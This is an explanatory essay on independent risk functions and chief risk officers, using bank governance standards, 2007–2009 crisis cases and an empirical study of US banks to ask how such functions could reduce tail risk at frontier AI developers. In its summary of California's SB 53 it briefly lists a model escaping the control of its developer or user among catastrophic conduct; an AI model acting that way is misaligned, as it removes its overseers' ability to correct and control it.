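# Independent Risk Functions at Frontier AI Developers and the Reduction of Tail Risk

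## What is an independent risk function, and how could it reduce tail risk?

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who oversees risk across a whole company. The CRO and their staff form the company's risk function. They identify and measure risks, challenge the people who take them, and report what they find, but they do not run the business activities that create the risks. The arrangement is most familiar from banks. Companies that build the most capable AI models could adopt it for the same reason banks do, which is to make very large, very rare losses even rarer. Whether a risk function can do that depends on what its staff can see and whether anyone has to listen to them.

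### Who oversees risk in a bank

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from many countries, set the international standard in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). Under Principle 6, on risk management, the risk function's staff identify the bank's material risks and measure its exposure to them. They develop company-wide risk limits, which the board reviews and approves, and monitor whether the business stays within them. They also run an early-warning system for breaches.

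A risk function's job includes identifying aggregate risks, which appear only when someone adds up the positions of separate departments. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, on firms that failed to do this. Senior managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) on their own books but missed further exposure to the same mortgages through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities. No single department could have seen the total, which is probably the clearest argument for a company-wide risk function.

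The CRO's counterpart on the board is the risk committee, a group of directors who oversee risk and receive the risk function's reports. The Basel principles require one at systemically important banks and strongly recommend one elsewhere, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023). The US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), are stricter about the committee's form: it must be independent, deal only with risk, have a written charter, report directly to the full board and hear from the CRO at least once a quarter.

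The committee oversees the company's risk appetite. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on internal governance*, written for banks and investment firms in the EU, define risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that an institution is willing to take on in pursuit of its objectives. Risk appetite must stay within the institution's risk capacity, which is the most risk it could bear given its capital, controls and regulatory constraints. A bank that could survive a $5 billion loss might decide not to accept a serious chance of losing more than $1 billion. The risk function turns that decision into numerical limits for each desk.

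The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the three lines model, the usual way to divide these duties. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the risks of doing so. The second line, which includes the risk function, supports and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, tests whether risk management and controls work and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, applies the model to AI companies. He notes that it has critics but that most listed companies use it.

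A risk function takes part in decisions and an internal audit department does not, although the two are easy to confuse because both criticise and both may report to directors. A CRO helps to decide how large a position may grow. An auditor who had helped with that could no longer vouch for the limit, so under the IIA's model auditors make no management decisions and decline to give assurance on any activity for which they recently had responsibility. This makes auditors more independent but keeps them further from the decision. An audit can establish that a bank ignored its own limits, whereas the risk function is there to object while the bank is still considering the trade.

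A technical safety team at an AI developer is also different from a risk function. Its members train models to refuse dangerous requests, build filters and monitors, or test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Building a safeguard is first-line work because the team owns the safeguard and has a stake in its success. Testing is closer to second-line work, provided that the testers can report a bad result to someone other than the manager who wants to release the model. The IIA's model allows one team, or even one person, to hold both roles, so it is hard to tell from a job title which role someone has. A risk function would also have to ask questions that no safety team can answer about itself, such as whether the team has enough staff and time to test properly.

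### Four things that "independent" can mean

Calls for an independent risk function are common, and they run together several arrangements that a company can grant or withhold separately.

The reporting line determines whom the chief risk officer (CRO) answers to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the CRO of a US bank holding company (a company that owns banks) must report directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The directors then hear bad news without the chief executive filtering it, though the chief executive is still one of the CRO's two bosses.

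According to BIS's summary of the Basel principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the hiring and removal of a CRO and any other change to the post. Approval gives the board less control than choosing the CRO itself would, because a chief executive can still propose the candidate or tell the directors that the current CRO has become difficult to work with.

The US rule also requires the company to ensure that the CRO's pay is consistent with an objective assessment of the risks. A CRO whose bonus rises with the year's profit earns money from the same risks he or she should be reporting.

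Neither the Basel Committee's text nor the US rule clearly gives a CRO the power to halt a trade, let alone a product line. Under the Basel text, the risk function should have authority to oversee risk-taking. The US rule makes the CRO responsible for reporting deficiencies in risk management and resolving them in a timely manner.

A risk officer may brief the directors every quarter and still depend on the chief executive for both job and bonus. Another may have a formal veto that nobody expects to last once it is used. The IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because support and challenge are part of how managers decide. This is less of a defect than it sounds, because a risk function that took no part in decisions would duplicate internal audit.

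### Tail risk, and which harms count as catastrophic

Tail risk is the risk of rare and very large losses, which lie in the tail of a probability distribution. Banks commonly measure it in two ways. Value at risk is a cutoff. For example, a bank's one-day 95% value at risk is the loss it exceeds on only 5% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst 5% of days.

Two hypothetical banks each trade for 100 days. Each loses $9 million on its sixth-worst day, so both have a 95% value at risk of $9 million. The first bank's losses on its five worst days are $10, $11, $12, $13 and $14 million, which average to an expected shortfall of $12 million. The second bank has the same losses except that it loses $454 million on its worst day, which raises its expected shortfall to $100 million. Value at risk is the same for both banks because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond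 the cutoff.

Ellul and Yerramilli's study of US banks compares a version of expected shortfall with a Risk Management Index, their score for the strength and independence of a bank's risk function. They measure tail risk as the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days), with the sign reversed. This is a sensible measure of losses that have occurred or that investors have begun to fear, but a bank can still score well if it has taken a terrible risk, kept it hidden and been lucky all year.

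For AI developers, both the actors and the losses need different definitions. Schuett defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A frontier AI developer is any organisation that develops them. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, whereas California's law sets a fixed one. According to *California's SB 53*, a guide to the statute by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning.

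The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also sets a threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the conduct covered includes a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

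OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than the Californian law. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* counts "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" among systemic risks, which is close to the Californian phrasing. Still, an accident that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the Californian law but fall well short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. A risk function would need to know which threshold applies before it could propose any limits.

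### Why people take tail risks that nobody else can see

In *Rethinking Capital Regulation*, written while the financial crisis was still unfolding, Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008) asked why banks in the business of selling mortgage securities held so many bad ones themselves. The explanation they favored was that incentives and risk controls inside the banks had broken down. It starts with how hard it is to tell, over short periods and especially with new products, whether a manager's high returns come from skill or are compensation for a risk that has not yet materialized.

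The classic way to exploit this is to sell insurance against an infrequent event and treat the whole premium as income. Suppose a trader sells such insurance for $10 million a year, and each year there is a 2% chance that the bank must pay out $1 billion. The average payout is $20 million a year, twice the premium, so the trade costs the bank an average of $10 million a year. But the trader receives 10% of each year's profit and gives nothing back after a loss, which means a $1 million bonus in 98 years out of 100.

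The chance of ten years in a row without a payout is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If the bank closes the desk after the first payout, the trader can expect roughly $9 million in bonuses over the decade. The bank can expect to lose about $91 million, not counting the bonuses.

A colleague who makes $10 million a year through real skill, with no hidden danger, would have the same record as this trader after ten years without a large loss. A manager who initially thought a trader was equally likely to be either type should raise the probability of skill only from 50% to 55% after seeing such a record.

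If the bank made the trader set aside $20 million a year for the eventual payout, the trade would show a loss from the first day and nobody would want it. But someone has to know about the 2% chance of a payout to set that amount. Given that probability, the desk's expected shortfall over the worst 5% of possible years is $390 million. Someone who had data from only the ten quiet years would do the same calculation and get a profit of $10 million.

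Kashyap and colleagues give a real example from the Swiss bank UBS. UBS apparently charged its traders very little for the capital behind top-rated mortgage securities and let them count everything above that charge as income. A UBS desk that packaged debt into new securities earned fees of about 1.25% to 1.5% on riskier deals, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% on safer ones. Part of the difference was compensation for the risk of UBS being left with securities it could not sell, but the desk booked that part as earnings.

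Fixing the traders' bonuses would not be enough, since the people above them are in a similar position. Investors judge chief executives partly by comparing their banks' earnings with those of rivals. When some leading banks earn high returns legitimately, the heads of the others can keep up by taking excessive risks, even if they know this creates no real value. Kashyap and colleagues quote Chuck Prince, then chairman of Citigroup, who told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance."

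On this account, risk managers may understand the incentives well and still be unable to control them. Rare events provide little data for estimating the odds, and without an agreed model, a risk manager can only impose limits that look crude and subjective. These limits restrict the people who seem to be the bank's most profitable employees, and executives under pressure for profits will dislike them. Every further good year strengthens the trader's case against the limits, so the risk function may be weakest when the danger is greatest.

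One of the paper's examples is the investment bank Merrill Lynch. According to former Merrill executives who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, Jeffrey Kronthal had informally capped the firm's exposure to collateralised debt obligations (securities that bundle many debts together) at $3 billion to $4 billion. Merrill dismissed him in mid-2006, near the peak of the housing market. The firm's holdings were soon growing by $5 billion to $6 billion a quarter.

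These are anecdotes, and the paper contains no test of the theory. Ellul and Yerramilli also offer a competing explanation, that bank managements may have judged risk by past experience and overlooked events that seemed improbable. Both explanations could easily be true of the same bank, but they have different implications for a risk function. If traders know about the danger and profit from it, the function needs power over them, but if nobody knows, power is little use and the function needs better ways of detecting risk.

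Ellul and Yerramilli also explain why the remedy might have to come from inside the bank. Lenders have less reason to police a bank when they expect deposit insurance or a government rescue to cover their losses, and the largest banks are hard to take over. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a bank's high returns reflect better performance or compensation for hidden tail risk, especially as banks grow more complex. Their main hypothesis is therefore that banks with strong and independent risk functions should have lower tail risk, other things equal.

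An AI developer could make the same kind of bet as an insurance desk by cutting its safety testing short to release a model sooner. If nothing goes wrong, it looks to outsiders much like a company that tested thoroughly and worked fast. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably in models and go undetected, in which case even the people making the bet may not know the odds.

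### From a warning to a prevented disaster

For a risk function to prevent a disaster, its staff must detect the risk and warn the board. The board must then decide against the business, and the remedy it orders must work.

An independent risk function can do reasonably well at every step and still fail to prevent most disasters. Nobody has measured the real odds, but as an illustration, suppose the function detects 60% of the risks that would otherwise end in disaster, and 80% of those warnings reach the board in a form that directors can follow. If the board then sides with the risk function half the time, and the remedy works in 70% of those cases, the function prevents about 17% of disasters (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168).

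| Change to the odds | Share of disasters prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Every warning reaches the board (0.8 to 1) | 21% |
| Every remedy works (0.7 to 1) | 24% |
| Better detection (0.6 to 0.9) | 25% |
| A firmer board (0.5 to 0.9) | 30% |

The board's decision is the weakest link in this example, so improving it helps the most. Even with perfect detection, reporting and remedies, a board that sides with the business half the time will let half the disasters through. The theory of Kashyap and colleagues implies that this link weakens in good times. If a long run of profits lowers the board's figure from 0.5 to 0.2, the function prevents less than 7% of disasters, even though its staff, budget and organisation chart are unchanged.

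Different forms of independence affect different parts of this chain. A direct reporting line helps the warning reach the directors. Protection from dismissal and pay that doesn't depend on profits help with that too, and they probably also improve the search for risks, since an officer who fears being fired or shares in the profits has reasons not to look very hard. None of these measures makes directors vote against their most profitable business.

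The power to stop an activity moves the decision from the board to the officer. If the officer would use it nine times out of ten, the result becomes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%. This power also has the largest downside, because the officer will sometimes halt something harmless. A chief executive who has seen that happen a few times may start looking for a more agreeable officer, so the power is worth little without some protection against dismissal.

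Each figure in the chain must apply to the risks that got through the earlier steps. Risks that are easy to detect are often also easy to explain to a board, so a risk function can do well on ordinary losses and much worse on tail losses. The chain also leaves out deterrence. Traders who expect scrutiny may never propose the worst trades, and counting warnings would miss this benefit. But people also learn what the risk function measures and can take risks it doesn't measure, as the pay rules at UBS encouraged traders to do.

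Ellul and Yerramilli's alternative hypothesis is that risk functions have no real effect on tail risk. Banks may appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but leave the real power with the trading desks, so decisions hardly ever go against the business. Or traders may change a bank's exposures faster than even a sophisticated risk team can follow, so detection fails. In either case, one factor in the product is close to zero, and excellent work at every other step cannot make up for it.

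## What did bank risk officers do in the crisis of 2007–2009?

UBS and Lehman Brothers, two of the banks hurt most by the crisis, both had risk departments, limits and stress tests. Official inquiries have reconstructed much of what risk staff at these and other banks knew, whom they told and how their superiors responded. The process of detecting and fixing problems failed at different stages in different banks, and in a few it worked.

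### How eleven large firms differed

In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors from five countries, published an early comparison of large firms, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*. The supervisors had sent a long questionnaire to eleven global banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. They wanted to know which practices separated the firms that had done well so far from those that had not.

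Most of the losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by subprime mortgages. A CDO divides the income from its debts into slices. The lowest slice absorbs losses first, and the "super-senior" slice at the top loses money only after the slices below it are worthless. Rating agencies gave super-senior slices their highest grade, AAA, and some firms kept large amounts of them without understanding how much they could lose.

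The better firms had mostly heard about the problem earlier. At some of them, managers took their concerns to the chief executive and the chief risk officer as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge cheaply. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually every firm were discussing the problem, so the better firms were ahead by a matter of months.

Firms with smaller losses checked for themselves what their securities were worth. They distrusted the ratings from credit rating agencies and employed people who could analyse the underlying loans. Once the market had frozen, some made a trading desk sell part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. Firms with larger losses kept valuing super-senior slices at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

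The better firms priced internal funding according to risk. They charged each business for the funding it might need in a bad market, so a desk that wanted to accumulate assets had to pay to do so. Their managers compared several measures of risk, sometimes including the size of a position before any hedges. Managers at other firms tended to rely on a few measures with outdated assumptions that nobody challenged. At some firms, risk managers had trouble getting their superiors to take severe stress tests seriously because the scenarios seemed extreme.

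The Senior Supervisors Group noted that the independence of risk managers "was not cited as an issue" at any of the eleven firms. Risk managers at the firms that avoided large losses had independence and authority, but they also dealt directly with the heads of the businesses. The firms in trouble had less of this contact. This suggests that independence alone was not enough. But if all eleven firms had it, comparing them cannot show whether a firm without it would have done worse.

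The supervisors called their findings an interim assessment. They relied on judgement and on interviews with managers who already knew how 2007 had turned out, and they covered events only through the end of that year. Lehman had just finished a financial year with record earnings of more than $4 billion, so a firm in its position would have looked like one of the successes at that point, even though Lehman went bankrupt nine months later.

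### UBS: a risk that vanished from the reports

UBS had written down about $42.8 billion by mid-2008, far more than most of its competitors. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), about half of the write-downs came from super-senior slices, of which the bank held $50 billion just before the crisis. The Commission concluded that UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure until the beginning of August 2007.

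UBS's method of reporting hid its subprime exposure from senior managers. When its investment bank kept a super-senior slice, it usually bought some protection against losses, and UBS then left the hedged position out of the totals that senior managers saw. Some of this protection covered losses only up to 2–4% of the position's value. On a $100 million holding, it would have paid UBS at most $4 million, yet the whole $100 million would have dropped out of the report. Nobody gave senior management a concise total of the bank's subprime positions.

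UBS's risk controllers failed to detect the danger. The Commission found no evidence that they had recognised it and deliberately looked away. Like the traders they were supposed to check, they had relied too heavily on the AAA ratings. Someone had proposed harsher assumptions for the risk models, but the bank discarded them as unrealistic.

Other people at UBS had some of the information needed to see the danger. The bank's internal auditors were analysing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a UBS unit that had made similar investments. They told the Group Risk Subcommittee that an AAA-rated CDO slice, unlike an AAA-rated corporate bond, can suddenly lose its protection in a falling market. The Commission found no sign that anyone followed this point up. The subcommittee did order a review of whether the investment bank ran the same risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had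 begun. Meanwhile, UBS's own mortgage analysts were publishing plenty of evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. To see the danger, someone would have had to combine the auditors' point with the analysts' data.

The risk controllers were also badly placed to object. They approved deals one at a time and late in the process. For some hedges, UBS started the approval process only after it owned the securities, so refusing would have achieved little. Traders pressed for quick and favourable answers, and the Commission saw a tendency to get through the checks as fast as possible. In a report to shareholders, UBS admitted that its market risk controllers had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its holdings grew, according to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008). According to the same UBS report, quoted by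 Swissinfo, the bank had awarded bonuses for gross revenue without formally considering how good or lasting the earnings were.

A hard limit on the size of UBS's balance sheet might have helped, because it would have restrained trading desks whether or not anyone knew the odds of a loss, and it would have counted super-senior slices at full size. Several firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that they had rediscovered the value of simple caps for this reason. In March 2007 UBS's Group Risk Subcommittee rejected a request for hard limits and asked the treasurer to keep working on better internal charges for funding instead. UBS introduced hard limits only in the middle of that year. A limit in March would have come too late to undo the existing holdings, but it might have slowed the additions UBS was still making in the second quarter.

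The Commission treated the rejection of limits as a legitimate business judgement, but it held that UBS's overall failure to assess and limit the risk had violated the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct. The Commission had a stake in the findings, because it had supervised UBS before the crisis and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too. It also started from UBS's inquiry into itself. Its remark that no one could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold was convenient for both the bank and the Commission.

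The Sunday Telegraph (2008) published a harsher account. In the spring of 2002, according to the paper, UBS risk managers travelled to New York to study the bank's mortgage trades, which had reached about $25 billion. They reported that selling the positions would realistically take six months to a year, and they recommended a stress test. The test assumed that American property prices would fall by 20–30% and forecast a loss of $500 million, or 2% of the position. The risk managers still advised the bank not to let the business grow. The bank's top risk officer reportedly responded by suggesting they look for work elsewhere.

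UBS replied that its losses came from securities based on mortgages issued in 2006 and 2007, so the risk managers of 2002 could not have been warning about them. That is fair for those particular securities, but the managers had also warned that large mortgage positions would be hard to sell. In 2007 the CDO desk still believed it could sell about $50 billion of super-senior slices at short notice. Even so, a board that had seen the 2002 stress test would have found little reason for alarm. If the newspaper is right, the analysts' own superior in the risk function was the first to dismiss the warning.

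### Lehman Brothers: limits that moved

Lehman's risk staff measured a great deal and reported it to the board. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), prepared for the US bankruptcy court, describes a risk group of roughly 450 professionals with staff in every trading centre. The group was reputed to be one of the best in the industry, although Valukas's evidence for this includes one of Lehman's own presentations to its directors.

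Lehman expressed its risk appetite as the amount of money it was "prepared to lose" in a year from market movements, defaults by trading partners and other events. Managers discussed the figures at every meeting of the board's Finance and Risk Committee between 2006 and 2008, and went over the calculations with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every month, so they had regular opportunities to warn both.

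In 2006, however, Lehman's management chose to grow fast and take much more risk. The firm's average risk appetite figure was $41 million over its limit in July 2007, $608 million over in September and $708 million over in January 2008. Courthouse News reported from a congressional hearing that Lehman raised the limits after repeatedly breaching them. According to *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*, a Los Angeles Times column on the examiner's findings, the firm also left its riskiest property and private equity investments out of its stress tests.

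In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2010), the examiner said that Lehman's managers had decided in late 2006 to disregard another limit, the cap on the size of a single transaction, because it had cost the firm profitable deals. Lehman then closed dozens of deals far above the cap. In the summer of 2007, when some executives doubted that the firm could fund everything it had promised, Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, remarked that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits."

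Staffing is another sign that Lehman cared little about its risk function's authority. Valukas records that the firm had no global head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008, and no global head of credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007. Both posts were vacant while the firm was expanding. In late 2007 the firm also moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to another post and gave her job to its former chief financial officer.

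Risk control at Lehman therefore failed mainly in management's decisions. The risk function could calculate a limit and report a breach, but a limit does not restrain risk-taking if management raises it whenever the business reaches it. Detection was also weaker than the size of the department suggests, because of the gaps in the stress tests.

It is less clear whether keeping to the limits would have saved Lehman. The largest overshoot was less than 3% of the firm's capital of about $25 billion. Lehman held about $700 billion of assets against that capital, so a fall of less than 4% in their value would have wiped out the capital. It also borrowed huge sums day to day and could not have survived a sudden loss of confidence among its lenders. A risk function could have prevented these weaknesses only by opposing the firm's whole strategy in 2006, when the strategy was making money.

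### HBOS and Merrill Lynch: people who left

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008. In February 2009 he told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast. He said the chief executive then dismissed him and replaced him with someone who had no experience of managing risk. HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

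In *An accident waiting to happen*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) later called the risk function at HBOS "a cardinal area of weakness". This supports Moore's general complaint, but he had worked mainly on sales to retail customers, and the worst losses came from corporate lending. Even if his account is entirely accurate, HBOS could have followed his advice and still failed.

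Merrill Lynch's dismissal of Jeffrey Kronthal in 2006 was more closely connected to the eventual losses, because he had limited the CDO holdings that later lost value. But Kronthal ran a trading business and was not a risk officer. His limit was informal, so it ended when he left.

### Goldman Sachs: a warning that worked

Joe Nocera's *New York Times Magazine* article *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) describes how Goldman Sachs cut its mortgage exposure. In December 2006 the firm's mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row. The losses were not large, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, called a meeting of about 15 people, including risk managers and senior traders. They reviewed the firm's positions for hours. The traders felt the market would get worse, and the group decided to reduce Goldman's exposure.

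Goldman recognized the problem and acted on it quickly. The warning came from daily profits and losses, which can be measured without a model of rare events. The people who understood the positions were in the same room as someone who could order a change, and there were still buyers for mortgage securities. The Senior Supervisors Group found much the same pattern at the more successful firms.

The story comes largely from Goldman's own executives, who told it after they knew the decision had paid off. Nobody would remember the meeting if mortgages had recovered in January 2007. The story is also more about a powerful finance chief than an independent risk officer. The decision protected Goldman but didn't make the mortgages any safer, since someone else had to buy what Goldman sold or take the other side of its hedges.

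### Bad luck or failed risk management?

René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, argues in *Risk Management Failures* (2008) that a large loss does not prove that risk management failed. The risk manager's job is to measure risks correctly and explain them to top management, who may decide that the expected profit justifies a risk and sometimes lose money. In his view, risk management fails if risk managers mismeasure or overlook a risk, or do not tell top management about it.

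Suppose a board accepts a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion in return for an extra $500 million in profit. The expected loss is only $100 million a year, so the bet may be sensible for a bank that can absorb the loss. If 40 banks make such bets independently, the chance that at least one suffers the loss within a year is about 33% (1 − 0.99^40). If one did, investigators would examine that bank's files and not those of the other 39, although all 40 had managed the risk equally well.

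The Senior Supervisors Group found that some of the eleven firms it studied had recognised the growing risks and accepted them. These firms' results varied.

This defence does not fit UBS. Its directors had kept a conservative risk appetite up to August 2007 and did not know that the bank was exceeding it, so they cannot have accepted the risk knowingly. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission treated bad luck as only an additional factor. The reintegration of Dillon Read into the investment bank had absorbed senior managers' attention at the worst possible time.

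Lehman is a harder case, since its management chose to take more risk and its directors regularly saw the figures. If they raised the limits with accurate information, Stulz would have to call the result a bad bet. But Lehman's stress tests omitted its riskiest assets, so nobody could use them to weigh the risk properly. A board's authority to accept risk is also limited. Directors may gamble with their shareholders' money, but the losses of 2008 also fell on taxpayers and workers who had not agreed to the risk.

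Even without Stulz's objection, cases chosen because a bank collapsed are weak evidence of how often warnings matter. Suppose 20 of 100 banks fail, and inquiries find ignored warnings at 16 of them. If 64 of the 80 survivors also ignored warnings, the share is 80% in both groups, and ignoring a warning does not help predict which banks will fail. If only 8 survivors ignored warnings, two-thirds of the banks that ignored them failed, compared with about 5% of the rest. Inquiries that examine only the failed banks cannot distinguish between these two situations.

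The cases can show how a particular step in risk oversight fails. UBS shows that a bank can lose track of $50 billion of securities it owns, and Lehman shows that a board committee can hear about risk at every meeting while the firm keeps raising its risk limits. The comparison of eleven firms is a little more informative because it includes some that did well. But eleven firms are too few to separate the effect of a strong risk function from that of a cautious chief executive, who may be the reason the firm has a strong risk function.

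## Did banks with stronger risk functions suffer smaller tail losses?

A 2013 *Journal of Finance* study by Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether large US banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk. They took the 100 largest bank holding companies at the end of 2007 and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares, since only listed companies file the reports that describe how they manage risk. These 72 held 78% of the US banking system's assets. Ellul and Yerramilli used the filings for 1994 to 2009 to score each bank's risk function in each year, then compared the score with the bank's tail risk a year later.

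This mostly avoids the selection problem in the official inquiries. Some selection remains, because a bank that collapsed or sold itself before the end of 2007 is missing from the data for every year. The main sample also leaves out investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, although a separate test includes ten of them.

### How the index works

The Risk Management Index (RMI) combines six facts about a bank. Four concern the CRO and two concern the board committee that oversees risk:

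- whether the bank has a CRO, or an officer with another title who oversees risk across the whole company
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether he or she is among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance
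- whether the committee met more often that year than the average committee in the sample

Ellul and Yerramilli measure a CRO's power by comparing the CRO's pay with the chief executive's, because a bank that pays the two nearly the same probably listens to its CRO. They left out shares and options because a CRO with a lot of them may not want to restrain the traders. But they counted cash bonuses, so a CRO whose bonus rises with profits gets a higher score for it.

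Most of the pay ratios in the index also rely on guesses about what a CRO earned. US companies have to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was among them in fewer than a third of cases. For the rest, the paper assumes that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth person on the list. For banks with no CRO, it uses the chief financial officer's pay where available. The paper argues that these assumptions make an effect harder to detect, and it reports stronger results when banks without a CRO get a zero.

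To turn six items into one number, the authors used principal component analysis. The index is a weighted sum,

RMI = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆,

where each z is one of the items on a common scale and each w is its weight. The method picks the weights that spread the banks' scores as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This favours items that tend to go together. If banks that make the CRO an executive also tend to pay the CRO well, both items get large weights.

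The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which items matter most. But the weights depend only on how the items vary together, not on losses. An experienced risk committee would get little weight if having one were unrelated to how banks treated their CROs, even if it were the only thing that restrained traders.

Scores averaged about 0.6, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.28. Wells Fargo had the highest average score for 2005 and 2006, at 1.27, and JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18. Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. Corus Bankshares, a Chicago property lender whose bank failed in 2009, had the lowest score, 0.14. An above-average score did not guarantee survival, since Wachovia scored 0.83 and had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

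### How large was the difference?

Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks' average RMI for 2005 and 2006 with their tail risk in the crisis years, 2007 and 2008. They adjusted for the banks' size, profitability, capital, bad loans, deposits and total lending at the end of 2006. A bank with an RMI one standard deviation higher had 10.6% lower tail risk, which means its loss on an average bad day was about 0.8 percentage points smaller. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 3% to 18%.

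When the comparison was extended to 1995–2010, banks with a Risk Management Index (RMI) one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk. Within the same bank over time, an RMI one standard deviation higher was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk.

The average bank's shares fell by an average of 4.7% on the 13 or so worst days of the year. A 13.2% reduction would bring that average loss down to about 4.1%. For a bank with a stock market value of $10 billion, shareholders would lose about $410 million on an average bad day instead of $470 million. With the smaller estimate, a 5.4% reduction, they would lose about $445 million.

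A difference of that size is useful, but it falls far short of preventing a catastrophe. The 1995–2010 figures cover each bank's 13 worst days of every year, including calm years, so most of those days were ordinary bad days. A CRO who reduces losses on such days might not prevent the single loss that would destroy the bank.

The 13.2% figure also describes a change in RMI that few banks made, and it is extrapolated from much smaller changes. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, a bank's identity, the calendar year and the bank's measured characteristics together account for about 95% of the variation in RMI. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 points, about a fifth of the 0.28-point change used to calculate the 13.2%. A change of 0.06 points would be associated with only about 3% lower tail risk.

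Before any adjustment for other differences between banks, the correlation between RMI and the next year's tail risk over the whole period is −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Large banks tended to have both stronger risk functions and higher tail risk, which hides any benefit unless the analysis adjusts for size. The adjustment is reasonable, but the whole-period result depends on getting it right. The crisis years are more reassuring, since banks with higher RMI scores had visibly lower tail risk even before any adjustment.

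### Did strong risk functions cause the lower risk?

A cautious board may appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid dangerous investments. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. It can produce their main result even if CROs do not reduce risk themselves.

Suppose that risk functions have no effect on losses, and that half of all banks are cautious and lose 4% on an average bad day while the other half are aggressive and lose 5%. If 80% of the cautious banks but only 20% of the aggressive ones have a strong risk function, banks with strong risk functions lose 4.2% on average and the others lose 4.8%. This gap of 0.6 percentage points is as large as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found when they compared each bank with itself over time.

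The opposite can happen through the study's "hedging channel", in which banks that plan to take large risks build strong risk functions because they need them. Suppose a bank with a big trading business would lose 6% on an average bad day, and its CRO reduces this to 5%. A savings bank with no CRO loses 4%. Comparing the two would suggest that CROs make banks riskier, even though the trading bank's CRO prevented a sixth of its loss. This bias would make the study's estimates smaller than the true effect.

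The sample contains signs of both. Banks with less capital and larger derivatives businesses tended to have higher scores, as did banks whose chief executives earned more when the share price swung widely, which fits the hedging channel. Banks with fewer financially experienced directors also had higher scores, perhaps because they needed to find that expertise elsewhere.

To separate the two channels, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks reacted to the 1998 Russian financial crisis, which caused sudden large losses. The worst-hit banks should have strengthened their risk functions the most if banks choose those functions to match their risks, but should have changed little if a bank's culture is fixed.

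Banks with above-median tail risk in 1998 scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the RMI over the next decade than other banks of similar size. Scores rose throughout the industry after 1999, but no faster at the banks that had suffered most. The test for 1998–2000 alone covers only 37 banks, so it could easily have missed some catching up. A test on year-to-year changes through 2009 is more precise and also shows no catching up. The paper also cites Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), who found that the institutions with the worst results in 1998 were among the worst again in 2007 and 2008.

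The 1998 evidence weakens the claim that risk functions reduce tail risk, because it favours the business model channel, the one that would make risk functions look more effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli best answer the objection that culture explains their result by comparing each bank with itself over time. If a bank has always been cautious, its caution cannot explain why its tail risk fell in the years after its score rose. However, the comparison does not rule out a change in culture. A new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the drop in tail risk from the sale would then look like an effect of the promotion.

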